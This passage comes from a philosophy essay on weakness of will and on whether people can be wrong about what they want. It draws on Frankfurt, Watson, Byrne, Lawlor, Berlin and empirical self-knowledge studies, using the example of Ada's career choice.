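- Rocky decides to play football although he thinks it best not to, and then loses his nerve and stays away.
- Kima thinks it best to seduce a colleague, plans to, and does.

Because these stories differ in many ways, May and Holton ran a second experiment with 274 students. Its four stories were all about Carl, whose doctor has advised him against skydiving. Participants in both experiments used a seven-point scale, with 4 as the neutral point, to rate how far they agreed that the character displayed weakness of will.

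| What the character acts against | First experiment | Mean | Second experiment, mean |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Judgment and resolution | Newman | 5.57 | 4.01 |
| Judgment only | Christabel | 4.29 | 3.00 |
| Resolution only | Rocky | 4.19 | 3.54 |
| Neither | Kima | 3.08 | 2.00 |

In both experiments, acting against a judgment and breaking a resolution each raised the ratings significantly. This counts against Holton's original claim that only resolutions matter. It also counts against Mele's view that either kind of violation is enough, because people were neutral or disagreed when a case had only one. May and Holton conclude that "weakness of will" is a cluster concept with no strict definition, and that people apply it more confidently when a case has more of its typical features.

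The ratings for Carl are puzzlingly low. May and Holton suspected that people see less weakness when nothing morally bad happens, and tested this with 117 students. In each story, Phil resolves to stay at home and read but goes out with friends. The average weakness rating was 5.23 when he skipped French classics for pizza and a film, and 5.73 when he skipped them to drink and pick fights with immigrants. When he skipped Nazi texts instead, the averages were 4.89 and 5.52. Bad behaviour raised the ratings by only about half a point. The harmless evening out still scored more than a point higher than Carl's jump in the comparable story, so moral neutrality cannot be the whole explanation. Mele suggested that Carl's ratings were low because it sounds odd to call someone weak for jumping out of a plane.

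These surveys suggest that people would disagree about whether Bea was weak-willed if she had never resolved to refuse the firm. They cannot establish whether akrasia is possible or irrational.

### Huckleberry Finn

Sam and Newman judge sensibly but act against their judgment. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) discusses Mark Twain's Huck, whose judgment is terrible. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi by raft with his friend Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that slavery is right, and his conscience tells him that he is wronging Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, and Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. When two slave hunters ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell them the truth but cannot get the words out. He says "He's white,"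 and afterwards thinks he has been weak and wicked.

Bennett points out that every reason Huck can give himself favors turning Jim in. The only thing against it is his sympathy, which makes him feel sick at what he is about to do. Bennett infers that our sympathies can be better than our principles.

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder use the term "inverse akrasia" for cases like Huck Finn's, in which someone acts against her judgment and does something better than what she judged best. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, notes that these cases are very mixed, since someone might do the right thing out of fear or inattention. Arpaly and Schroeder also claim that Huck is moved by good moral reasons, such as Jim's need for help, but has no idea that they are good reasons. Holton calls this "moral blindsight", after the condition in which patients can respond to objects they are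 not aware of seeing.

Zoë Johnson King argues that anyone who has no idea that he is doing the right thing does it by accident and deserves no moral credit. Holton replies that cyclists briefly turn the handlebars left to go right. Most have no idea that they do this, but they have learned to do it reliably, so it is no accident. James Montmarquet also denies that Huck Finn is praiseworthy, because Huck lacks the belief that he should help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects that conclusion.

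Holton doubts that Twain's Huck is akratic. When Twain read the episode aloud on tour in 1895, he added a line in which Huck says he couldn't tell whether he was doing right or wrong. Huck would then have no settled judgment to act against. He would still be weak-willed in Holton's sense, because he breaks his promise to protect Jim and then abandons his plan to turn Jim in. Tenenbaum also doubts that Huck's remarks about right and wrong are better evidence of his judgment than his actions are. But Twain added the 1895 line about ten years after the novel appeared, and in the published text Huck says afterwards that he "knowed very well" he had done wrong, which leaves room for Bennett's reading.

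Holton accepts that people often do the right thing akratically. But he thinks they are rarely moved by good reasons without recognising them, partly because they like to think well of themselves and would be glad to discover that their motives were good. This gives us less reason to doubt that Ada could be moved by a desire she does not recognise, because she would gain no moral credit by discovering that she wants to play the cello, and she might be embarrassed to have been wrong for so long.

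### Can it be rational to act against one's judgment?

Arpaly argues that it can be more rational to act against one's best judgment than to follow it. Emily, the chemistry student who keeps deciding to persevere, has good reasons to quit. Her talents do not suit a career in chemistry, and she is very different from the people who thrive in the program. If her unhappiness drives her to quit on impulse, she acts against one of her beliefs but in line with many of her other beliefs and desires. Arpaly thinks that a best judgment "is just another belief" and has no special authority. In a passage from *Unprincipled Virtue* quoted in *Rational Akrasia* (2009), she says that following a bad judgment can make someone seriously irrational when defying it would make her only trivially so. Robert Audi also thinks that an akratic action may be rational on balance, although its akrasia always counts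 somewhat against it.

Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily has reasoned badly even though quitting is a good idea, because she reached a conclusion about what her reasons support and then ignored it. Arpaly's view is also hard to use as advice, though she does not offer it as advice. If Emily came to believe that she ought to quit, quitting would no longer be akratic.

These replies do not show that it would be more rational for Emily to stay. A person can respond to evidence that she leaves out of her deliberation, and Emily's unhappiness is a response to how badly the program suits her. If she quit because of a passing bad mood, Arpaly's defence would be much weaker.

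In case B, Ada is in some ways like Emily. Given the utilities assumed earlier, she does better by acting against her judgment. But this does not make her more rational than in case A. The man who drinks petrol because he reasonably takes it for gin is unlucky, not irrational. If Ada has good grounds for thinking she wants to be a lawyer, she is similarly unlucky in case A. Arpaly's argument applies to her only if she has been ignoring evidence, such as her happiness at rehearsals and the application deadlines she has let pass.

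### Which principle does each case break?

The table is based on the assumptions that each agent's judgment is unconditional, that Huck most wants to protect Jim, and that Sam wants the wine more than a clear head.

| | Thinks best | Most wants | Does | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | Abstaining | Drinking | Drinks | Holds | Fails |
| Bea | Music | Music | Law | Fails | Holds |
| Huck | Turning Jim in | Protecting Jim | Protects Jim | Holds | Fails |
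| Ada, case B | Law | Music | Music | Holds | Fails |
| Ada, case A | Law | Music | Law | Fails | Fails |

Sam, Bea, Huck and Ada in case B all act against their judgment, so one principle must fail for each of them. Ada in case B has the same pattern as Huck, but she is mistaken about what she wants, while he is mistaken about what is right. In case A, Ada does what she judges best but breaks both principles, because she most wants to do something else and does not do it.

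Davidson's distinction between conditional and unconditional judgments might explain case B. Ada could judge that her reasons as a whole favour law, and still conclude, each time an orchestra calls, that it is better to accept. The distinction does not explain case A, where both kinds of judgment favour law. So if P2 is true, Ada wants to take the law job more than she wants to turn it down.

That may be correct. P1 and P2 concern desires to perform particular actions, whereas Ada most wants a life of playing music. She also wants whatever career she most wants, and she believes that signing will give her that. So on the day, she may want to sign more than she wants to refuse, in which case neither principle fails. Her desire to sign would then be like the other man's desire to drink what is in his glass. He really has that desire, but only because of a false belief, and he would lose it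 if he learned the truth.

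## Whether a person can be mistaken about their own desires

If people cannot be wrong about what they want, then Ada cannot want to sign because of a false belief about her own desires. Gilbert Ryle attacked a view, which he attributed to Descartes, that rules out such mistakes because a mind is constantly aware of its own states and never wrong about them. Byrne, in *Knowing What I Want*, finds this view far too strong. He imagines an office worker, Jim, who thinks he wants a cup of tea. Jim could be wrong, but we would normally take his word for it, and he earns our trust by drinking the tea with visible satisfaction. If Jim said that he wanted to run the company, or to stay single forever, it would not be strange to doubt him. Ada's claim that she most wants to be a lawyer is more like these claims than the one about tea.

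### What she would be wrong about

The most widely held theory of desire is the action-based theory. In Michael Smith's version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Ada's mistake would then be a false prediction about her own conduct. She thinks she would choose law over music if nothing interfered, and she would not. Peterson (2017), following Brie Gertler, points out in *A Puzzle about Desire* that people may have to generalise from how they have acted before to know how they would act in some situation. Anyone who had watched Ada could do the same, so Bea might know better than Ada what Ada wants. This suits case B. In case A, everything Ada does points to law, so a defender of the theory has to treat her false belief as interference, like the packing that keeps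 a fragile glass from breaking.

A person may be disposed to do something without wanting to do it. Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make her double fault. This belief makes her serve that way, although she does not want to double fault. Warren Quinn imagines a man who switches on every radio he sees but has no interest in hearing anything. Smithies argues in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* that this man does not want to turn radios on, because the thought of doing so gives him no pleasure.

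On Smithies's own theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it when you imagine it, and the greater the pleasure, the stronger the desire. He specifies imagining because some desires vanish once we expect to satisfy them. His character Charlotte wants to watch an obscure sport again, but only as long as she doesn't know whether she will ever get the chance. On this theory, Ada is mistaken if she believes she wants a life in the law more than a life of playing, but would take more pleasure in a life of playing when she imagined the two. She might make this mistake because she has never imagined either life in detail, or because depression numbs her whenever she tries. But Smithies leaves little room for error about a desire she is currently feeling. If she is enjoying the thought of another glass of wine, that enjoyment is the desire, and she knows about it by knowing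 how she feels.

Stampe and Graham Oddie think that to desire something is for it to appear good to you. Ada judges the two careers equally good, but music may still look better to her, just as one of two lines can look longer even after she has measured them and found them equal. If it does, she wants music more. She would be mistaken about which career she wants more if she confused her opinion of law, which she may have picked up from her parents, with how law looks to her.

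Timothy Schroeder's theory leaves the most room for error about one's own desires, because it identifies desires with the mechanisms that drive unconscious learning from reward, and nobody observes those mechanisms in themselves.

### Looking at the thing itself

Byrne's account of how we know our desires starts from a remark by Gareth Evans about belief. Someone who wonders whether she believes there will be a third world war thinks about world politics, not about her own mind. Byrne turns this into a rule: if something is so, believe that you believe it. Anyone who follows the rule forms a true belief about her beliefs, because she cannot reason from a premise she does not believe.

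Byrne then looks for a similar rule for desire. "If doing something is the best option, believe that you want to do it" gives the wrong results. A man who would be delighted to eat at either of two restaurants wants to eat at both, though only one is best. Another man's best option is to have dinner with a bore who would be offended if he stayed at home, but he doesn't want to go. Byrne therefore replaces "best" with "desirable", in the sense of pleasant or excellent. Even this rule can fail. In Byrne's example, he is lying miserably on the sofa and knows that a bicycle ride by the river would be desirable, but he has no desire to take one. He thinks the rule usually leads to true beliefs, because people mostly want what they consider desirable. It would not mislead him on the sofa either, because he knows that he intends to stay there despite having no reason to, and this stops him from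 concluding that he wants to ride.

Lauren Ashwell, in *Knowing Our Desires*, argues that what people value differs from what they want too often for Byrne's rule to work. Her dentist tells her that flossing is desirable, and she believes it without wanting to floss. She can also want another drink while thinking it a bad idea. Byrne could reply that the drink is still desirable in at least one respect. But if that is enough for the rule to apply, the rule will imply that people have desires they plainly lack. For example, burning the family photographs would keep her warm on a cold night, but she has no desire to burn them.

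Ashwell considers whether we learn our desires from what looks desirable to us rather than from what we judge desirable, which would handle the dentist example. She also rejects this view, because people can like a thing and feel no motivation to get it. She cites research showing that children recognise at about two and a half that different people want different things, before they recognise that different people believe different things. This would be surprising if children learned their own desires from a desirability that seemed to belong to the object. She concludes that we have to pay some attention to ourselves to know what we want.

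In *Introspection, transparency, and desire*, Roche (2023) defends Byrne's approach by requiring a judgment about what is desirable all things considered. Learning the tuba would be desirable for Roche in some respects, since he values music and knows a great teacher, but he has no time and a bad back. He therefore judges that learning it is not desirable all things considered, and correctly concludes that he does not want to. The same requirement also resolves the photographs example.

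Ada can't use the rule to find out which career she wants more. She thinks both are desirable, all things considered, so by the rule she should believe that she wants both, and she does want both. Byrne explicitly leaves preference aside. Baker observes that people often know what they want most without thinking it is their best option. They must find out in some other way, and Ada could go wrong in doing so. If her parents have told her for years that the law is a fine career, she may have moved from believing them to believing that she wants it most, without ever finding it attractive.

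### Working it out from inner promptings

In *Knowing What One Wants*, Lawlor (2009) describes a method that could answer Ada's question. In Lawlor's example, Katherine is watching her young son sleep when she hears the words "Have another" in her head. She hadn't realised she was thinking about a second child. Later, while putting away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of how a newborn feels in her arms. When an acquaintance announces a pregnancy, she feels something like envy. She tries saying "I want another child" and waits to see whether she resists it. She might notice that the child she imagines is always just like her son, and decide that what she really wants is to have him all over again.

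According to Lawlor, Katherine is inferring the cause of her thoughts and feelings. Two signs suggest that she has inferred correctly. The desire explains why her mind keeps returning to these images, and her imagination changes once she has accepted it. The pangs stop, and she begins to ask how she might have another child instead of whether she wants one. Neither sign proves that she is right. Lawlor notes that some people are so uncomfortable not knowing what they want that they cling to the first answer they think of and try to live by it. Ada could have decided at nineteen that she wanted to be a lawyer, felt relieved to have an answer, and taken her relief as confirmation.

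In *What Do You Really Want?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, Quassim Cassam concludes that if we know our desires from evidence, we can misread that evidence. He thinks this is true even when we order a gin and tonic, though we may make the inference too quickly to notice it.

Smithies objects that Lawlor turns desires into theoretical entities that we never experience. Marcus, in *Knowing what you Want*, argues that inference yields the wrong kind of knowledge. His character Issa is hungry and asks her roommate to tell her what she wants. The roommate answers "Ice cream", because Issa is always glad after eating it and sorry after eating anything else. Issa heads for the freezer. She may know that she wants ice cream, but she is acting on her roommate's advice, and she may need willpower, since the thought of ice cream does not itself move her. On another night she wakes up craving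 ice cream and marches to the freezer. Marcus thinks she acts on her desire only in this second case.

Marcus is convincing about cravings, which nobody has to infer. But people choosing a career or deciding whether to have a child often have no craving that settles the choice. Marcus also accepts that Katherine's method can help her rediscover a desire she already had.

### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

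Lawlor assumes that there is already a fact about what Katherine wants. Baker doubts that there always is. He points out that we have no common scale for motivation and feeling, and that feelings are hard to compare even with one another. It is hard to know, for example, what it would mean to be exactly as proud of running a marathon as one is pleased to watch television. Motivation is also unstable, since an advertisement can change it. Despite these problems, there can be a fact about which of two desires is stronger when the difference is large, but there may not be one when it is small. It would be odd, though, if the question "What do I want?" had no answer in the very cases where people are most inclined to ask it, such as decisions about careers and children.

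His solution borrows from H. L. A. Hart's account of the law. If a rule bans vehicles from a park, there may be no fact about whether it bans skateboards until a court decides. The judge may intend only to report what the law is. But police and lawyers then follow her ruling, and because the law consists partly in how such people behave, her report becomes true. Baker calls a judgment that works in this way "verdictive", and argues that judgments about one's own desires can be verdictive too:

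1. The strength of a desire depends partly on how a person is disposed to act.
2. Someone who believes she wants one thing more than another will normally think it makes sense to plan for it, and to use her willpower on its behalf.
3. A reasonably rational person tends to become disposed to do what she thinks makes sense.
4. So her belief tends to give her some of the dispositions that make the desire stronger.

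David Velleman also thinks that beliefs about oneself can be self-fulfilling, but he explains this by a special drive to understand oneself, which Baker's account does not assume. On Baker's account, though, someone who knew that neither of her desires was stronger would have to believe something against her evidence to make it true. Baker accepts this and says that people are quite capable of it.

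He leaves considerable room for error. If one desire is already clearly stronger, a judgment that favours the other is false when the person makes it. It may become true later if it guides enough of what she does and imagines. It may also have no effect, because people are imperfectly rational. In case B, Ada has believed for three years that she wants to be a lawyer, and she is still playing the cello.

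Ada's feelings may also fail to follow her plans. Suppose that in case A, after ten years at the firm, she arranges her life around the law and never thinks of auditioning, but nothing at work pleases her as much as an evening of string quartets. On Baker's account, there may then be no fact about which career she wants more, so she would no longer be wrong in the way she was, but she would not be right either. Case A only requires that her desire for music be stronger on the day she signs, and it clearly is.

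### What moves Ada to sign?

Ada's false belief is not itself a desire, so something else must move her to choose law. She may have a general desire for whatever career she most wants, and choose law because she believes she wants it most. This explanation fits the Humean theory of motivation. Baker allows in a note that a desire to satisfy one's desires could help explain choices like Ada's, in addition to his own mechanism.

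But is the general desire strong enough? By Ada's actual desires, music had an expected utility of 55 in the earlier example and law had 36. Suppose that pursuing the career she most wants is worth a further *k* to her, on the same scale, and that *p* is her credence that law is that career. She will be moved more strongly to sign than to refuse if

36 + *pk* > 55 + (1 − *p*)*k*, which is to say (2*p* − 1)*k* > 19.

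If she is certain, *k* must exceed 19. If her credence is 0.75, it must exceed 38, and at 0.5 no value is large enough. So the explanation works if she cares a good deal about choosing by her strongest desire and is fairly confident about which one that is. It also implies that she will waver as her confidence falls. Her desire for music is stronger than her desire for law, but weaker than her desire for law combined with her misdirected desire to choose by her strongest desire.

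In most choices, as a critic may object, people want to play the cello or to practise law, and hardly ever want anything as abstract as "whatever I most want". But Ada has decided to choose by her desires. Like Marcus's Issa on her way to the freezer, she acts on a belief about her desire without feeling the desire itself, so we might expect her to need some willpower to get through the application forms.

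Her weaker desire for law might also explain why she signs, since her belief may have strengthened it in the way Baker describes. If it is now stronger than her desire for music, she signs because she most wants law, but then her belief is true and this is no longer case A. If it is still weaker, something else must also help to explain why she signs. Or perhaps her belief has strengthened her motivation to practise law without making law more attractive to her. She would then be right about what she wants in the behavioural sense and wrong in the sense of attraction. A strengthened desire can therefore help to explain a choice that rests on a mistake, but it cannot fully explain it.

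Ada might also continue out of habit or commitment. She may have been heading for the law since school, with each examination leading to the next. Byrne calls it a philosophical dogma that intentional action always involves desire. In his view, the man who dines with the bore intends to go but does not want to. If Byrne is right, Ada could form an intention to sign and act on it without any desire to sign. This explains how she keeps going once she has decided, but not why she decided on law. Explaining that choice requires her belief about what she wants and some concern to act on it, which Humeans will call a desire, though Byrne need not.

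The candidates make different predictions about what Ada would do if someone convinced her of the truth while she was holding the pen. If habit is moving her, she signs anyway. If it is a strengthened desire for law, she is at least torn. If it is the general desire, she puts down the pen for the same reason that she picked it up. By her own rule she would refuse to sign, so the general desire must be mostly what moves her. The description of case A is therefore coherent. Her false belief directs a desire she already has towards the wrong object, rather than taking the place of a desire.

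### What experiments have found

Psychologists have run many experiments on how well people know themselves. The most famous ones are more about why people want things, or whether they will like them, than about what they want.

Nisbett and Wilson, in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), describe asking 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. None of the shoppers mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have mattered. They were wrong about the cause of their preference, but nothing suggests that they were wrong about which pair they preferred. Newell and Shanks disputed even the error about causes in 2014, arguing that the shoppers probably compared the pairs in order and favoured the latest one unless it seemed worse. If so, the shoppers were not far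 wrong to say that they had chosen by quality. Bar-Hillel's 2015 review found that position effects depend on the layout and that shoppers often take products from the middle of a shelf, so people do not generally favour the rightmost item.

In 1993, Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home from a set of humorous posters and reproductions of paintings. Students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster took a humorous one 36% of the time, compared with 5% of the other students. About three weeks later, they were also less satisfied with their choice. Wilson thinks that people concentrate on reasons that are easy to put into words, and that these reasons temporarily change their attitudes. If so, the students who took humorous posters did want them at the time, but misjudged how satisfied they would be later. They might instead have preferred the paintings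 all along without realizing it, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Ada should perhaps be wary of lists of pros and cons, since it is easier to give reasons for a legal career than for playing the cello.

Later evidence is mixed. In 2006, Dijksterhuis and van Olden ran a modified version of the poster experiment and found that people who did a distracting task before choosing were happier with their posters than people who deliberated. But in 2015, Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested 399 participants and found no evidence for the broader claim that distraction improves complex choices.

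Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at once, and no more than 26% counting later suspicions. Some justified the choice by citing features, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. The group found the same "choice blindness" in shoppers tasting jam and smelling tea, who noticed fewer than a third of the switches. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) found that participants noticed 33% of switches under ordinary conditions, but 80% if an interviewer had first helped them review how they had chosen, so careful attention to one's own experience may help people catch such mistakes.

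These participants gave false reasons and forgot what they had chosen, but when they first pointed to a face, they were not wrong about which one they preferred. A 2014 follow-up by the same group is more relevant to Ada. People who had accepted a switched photograph became more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again. Falsely believing that they preferred the face had helped cause them to prefer it, as Baker would expect when neither preference is strong.

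Gilbert and Wilson use the word "miswanting" for wanting things that one will not like. In a 1998 study by Gilbert and colleagues, assistant professors predicted how happy they would be in the first few years after a decision about a permanent post. On a seven-point scale, they expected an average of 5.9 if they got the post and 3.4 if they did not. Among academics who had been through the decision in the previous five years, those who got the post reported an average of 5.2 and those who did not reported 4.7. Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that such gaps arise partly because people answer a question about their feelings in general as if it concerned their feelings about the event. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the gaps remain when researchers ask the question carefully.

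The professors were wrong about future satisfaction, but they did want the post. Marcus would classify many such errors as mistakes about desire, because he holds that a person knows what she wants only if the thing she pursues gives her the pleasure she anticipated. On his view, someone who longs for an affair with a film star and finds it miserable never wanted it, much as a Venus flytrap that closes on a finger was not after fingers. But this makes what a person wants today depend on how she will feel later, and it can't account for the ordinary experience of getting exactly what one wanted and being disappointed.

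*A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick et al., 2025) comes closest to showing that people can be mistaken about a present desire. Eastwick and colleagues asked 10,358 people in 43 countries how much they wanted each of 35 qualities in an ideal partner, then asked them to rate a partner or someone they were interested in. The researchers fixed their methods in advance, which matters because earlier studies had disagreed. People thought better of partners who matched their ideals, but the standardised effect was only 0.19, and it fell to 0.11 once the researchers allowed for qualities that nearly everyone wants. The average effect for a single quality was 0.04.

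The study also compares stated preferences with "revealed" ones, measured by how closely people's ratings of a quality went with their liking for the person, not by what they chose. Both men and women liked attractiveness more than they said, especially women. Women overstated the importance of earning potential, and men understated it. A woman who says she wants a partner with good prospects, but warms to people regardless of their prospects, may be mistaken about what she wants, as Ada is. Or she may want a partner who earns well because she wants a secure home, even though this desire has little influence on whom she likes. The ratings cannot distinguish these cases because they measure what attracts her, not everything she would try to get.

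## Which desires count as a person's own will

A person can be right about what attracts her and still object to the attraction. A woman who notices that she warms to handsome men regardless of their other qualities may wish that looks influenced her less. Harry Frankfurt based his account of the will on such attitudes in his 1971 essay, which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*.

Frankfurt calls a desire to do something, such as take a drug, a first-order desire. A second-order desire is about one's own desires. His example is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them. The doctor has no wish to take the drug, and he may make sure that he could not get it if the craving came. Frankfurt is more interested in second-order volitions, which a person has when she wants a particular first-order desire to move her to act. Her "will", in his usage, is whichever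 desire does move her.

He then compares three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible.

| | Which desire does he want to act on? | Is his will free? | Does he take the drug against his will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling addict | The desire to refrain | No | Yes |
| Wanton | He does not care | No | No |
| Willing addict | The craving | No | No, he takes it of his own free will |

The wanton addict may plan shrewdly to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants his craving to determine what he does. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would revive it if it faded.

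On this account, an agent acts against her will when two of her desires conflict and she acts on one while wanting the other to move her. Lacking free will is not enough, since all three addicts lack it. In Frankfurt's technical sense, the unwilling addict's craving *is* his will, so "against his will" here means against the will he wants to have.

Ada's second-order volitions are harder to identify than the addict's. In a footnote, Frankfurt mentions a man who admires someone so much that he wants to act on whatever desire moves his hero, without knowing what it is. Ada similarly wants her strongest desire about careers to determine her choice, whichever desire that is. Because she thinks it is the desire for law, she also wants the desire for law to determine her choice. In case A, she satisfies the specific volition and frustrates the general one, and in case B she does the reverse. Frankfurt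 sets such cases aside as non-standard. But Ada holds the specific volition only because of the general one and a false belief, so the general one better reflects what she wants her will to be. If so, she acts against her will when she takes the law job, although she approves of what she is doing.

### Watson's objection

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asks why a second-order volition should count as the agent's own any more than other desires do. The unwilling addict has a craving, a desire to refrain, and a desire that the desire to refrain should win. Watson points out that the last is just another desire. The addict might care as little about whether it prevails as the wanton cares about his cravings, and adding a third-order desire would only raise the same question again.

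Frankfurt anticipates the regress objection and answers that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson finds this answer arbitrary, since it amounts to refusing to consider still higher orders. He adds that if decisive commitment is what matters, a person could commit herself directly to a course of action, and the orders of desire would be unnecessary.

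Watson proposes that a person's will lies in what she values. For example, a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath wants to do it but sees nothing to be said for it. Watson distinguishes a person's valuational system, the considerations that lead her to judge what is best all things considered, from her motivational system, the considerations that move her to act. When her motivational system prevents her from doing what she most values, her own will obstructs her and her action is unfree. He thinks this fits deliberation better than Frankfurt's account, because people usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they would like to act on.

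Ada is an exception, since she does ask about her desires. Huck Finn is a harder case for Watson. Huck judges that he ought to turn Jim in, so by Watson's standard he seems to protect Jim against his will. Yet his sympathy for Jim looks at least as much his own as the rules he learned in a slave state. Watson can reply that those rules may not be Huck's values. He describes people who still feel that divorce is wicked only because of their upbringing, although they see no justification for staying married. Such attitudes resemble values, since people express them in moral language and feel guilty when they defy them. But unlike these people, Huck has not rejected what he was taught, so the reply works only if he would reject it on reflection.

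### Mistakes about higher-order desires and values

According to Frankfurt, people can deceive themselves about their second-order desires as much as about their first-order ones. An addict might believe, and tell everyone, that he hates his craving. When it fades during a long hospital stay, he grows uneasy, looks up the friends he used to take the drug with, and soon craves it again. A willing addict would behave this way. If he is one, he is sincere but wrong when he says that he takes the drug against his will. He might instead have conflicting second-order desires, in which case, according to Frankfurt, he is in danger of having no settled volition for his action to violate.

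People can also be wrong about what they value. Watson defines a person's values as the ends and principles that she would say define a good, fulfilling and defensible life, if she were calm and not deceiving herself. He warns that a strong desire can temporarily influence what she says is worthwhile. If a supposed value never inclines her to act when the occasion arises, this counts against her holding it. His definition rules out self-deception but not honest error. Ada, for example, might calmly and sincerely describe a good life as one of public service through the law, but be repeating her father's view.

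So on either account, what she sincerely says does not settle the question. Neither account deals with values that someone else has planted. In his introduction to the 1982 collection, Watson says that indoctrination is a problem for his own view as well as Frankfurt's. He notes that the citizens of *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them from birth, might act on exactly the desires they want to act on. One might hope to solve this problem by asking what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts, including how she came by her values.

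### What she would want if she knew everything

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton imagines Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, so milk will make him feel worse and clear fluids will help. A fully informed and rational Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, and Railton holds that this makes them good for him. David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), holds that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that a thing is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, mainly that we imagine it as fully and vividly as possible.

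These are theories of what is good or valuable. To say that an informed desire is already the person's *real will* is a further claim, one that some proposals for aligning AI with extrapolated human preferences encourage. The claim looks harmless in Lonnie's case because he wants to feel better and is mistaken about the means, so correcting him doesn't change his aim.

Frankfurt's doctor is a harder test. Suppose he can know vividly what the craving is like only by having it. Fully informed, he would want the drug, but he takes precautions against that desire and plainly does not regard it as his real will. Railton's version appeals instead to what the informed doctor would want the uninformed one to want, but this adviser is an addict, and his addiction may affect his advice. If he lacks the craving, he is not fully informed. Addiction is only an extreme example of how understanding can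 depend on desire. Watson remarks that someone with no appetite for food could not fully understand the value most people attach to dining.

Full information might change Ada just as much. She would have to imagine every working day of both careers. After imagining thousands of days as a cellist, she might be sick of the cello, and imagining grateful clients might give her a passion for justice. The informed Ada would then want law. It hardly follows that the real Ada, who has never felt that passion, is doing what she most wants when she signs.

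Information can reveal a desire a person already has or create a new one, and only a revealed desire is part of what the person wants now. If a friend reminds Ada how happy she has been at rehearsals, the reminder may reveal a desire that already explained her moods. But a passion she would acquire only by living through forty imaginary years of practice explains nothing in her present life. What Ada would want if informed is therefore evidence about her will, but the more the information would change her, the weaker that evidence is.

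### Forced to be free

The idea of a real will has a long political history. In *The Social Contract*, Rousseau looks for a form of association in which each member "may still obey himself alone, and remain as free as before". He proposes that everyone hand over all their rights to the community and submit to the direction of the general will. Each citizen shares in that will as a member of the sovereign people, so he obeys himself when he obeys the law. His private will may still conflict with the general will. Rousseau concludes that if anyone refuses to obey the general will, the whole community must compel him, which means only that "he shall be forced to be free" (quoted in LitCharts' *The Social Contract*).

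Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a lecture he first gave in 1958, describes how it can come to seem reasonable that a person who is coerced is acting on their own will. The argument starts with a person who wants to be their own master. People can be slaves to their passions, so this person comes to think of themselves as two selves, one that ought to rule and one that needs discipline. They call the ruling self their real self and identify it with reason. On this view, reason is the same in everyone, so someone wiser may know what the person's real self wants when the person does not. The real self may even be something larger than the person, such as a church, a nation or a state. Whoever represents it can then coerce the person and say that the person is only carrying out their own will.

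Berlin accepts that coercing a person for her own good may sometimes benefit her, and may even increase her freedom. He objects to the further claim that she has chosen what others force on her, because she would choose it if she were something she is not. He calls this a "monstrous impersonation". Someone who admits to coercing her has to justify it, but not if he can say that he is carrying out her will. He can then dismiss her protests as showing only how far her lower self is in control, and the more she objects to her treatment, the more of it she will seem to need. Berlin observes that a ruler who assumes his laws are rational will conclude that anyone who disapproves of them is irrational.

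Isaiah Berlin grants that the steps from self-mastery to coercion in the name of a "real self" are not all logically sound. He also grants that people could misuse the idea of non-interference in the same way, by saying that only the real self has a right to be left alone. He draws his evidence from history, citing the German philosopher Fichte, who held that the insight people will gain later justifies compelling them now, and the nationalist and communist dictators of the twentieth century.

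Slavery is wrong whether or not the slave resents it, so we can condemn it without attributing to slaves a desire for freedom that they deny. Rousseau says that slaves lose even the desire to escape and come to love their servitude. This might make us hesitate to adopt a rule of never attributing to people a want that they deny, since we would then have to say that these slaves live as they want to. But if the desire to escape really is gone, that is true, and destroying that desire is one of the worst things about slavery.

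### When a hidden want is a fair attribution

Refusing ever to attribute to someone a desire she doesn't recognize would be too strict, since friends often see what someone wants before she does. Brown and Shaw read Socrates as attributing a want to someone only on the basis of attitudes she already has. They contrast this with Norman Gulley's interpretation, in which what a person wants is what she would desire if she knew the good. An expert on the good could then say what a stranger wants without learning anything about her, but the standard Brown and Shaw describe would require the expert to first find something in her present beliefs and desires that leads to that want.

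A tyrant can still meet that requirement. In Berlin's paraphrase, Fichte tells the uneducated German that he wants to be a human being and that the state aims to satisfy this wish. The German no doubt does want this, but the wish is so general that a tyrant could claim almost any programme fulfils it. A fair attribution also needs a chain of reasoning from the attitude to the hidden want that the person can follow and dispute. If she rejects the attribution after thinking it over, her rejection must count as evidence against it.

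In a case that Berlin cites from John Stuart Mill, someone seizes a man who is about to step onto a collapsing bridge, because there is no time to warn him and he cannot wish to fall into the water. The man's desire to stay alive clearly counts as his own, since it is obvious and specific, and a minute later he can say whether his rescuer was right. Fichte's pupil, by contrast, may object only after an education designed to make him agree.

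### Does Socratic cross-examination pass?

When Socrates tells Polus what Polus really thinks, he offers to prove it from premises that Polus will grant, and Polus can refuse any of them. Socrates can compel him only by argument. When Callicles later loses patience and stops answering, Socrates has to supply both sides of the conversation.

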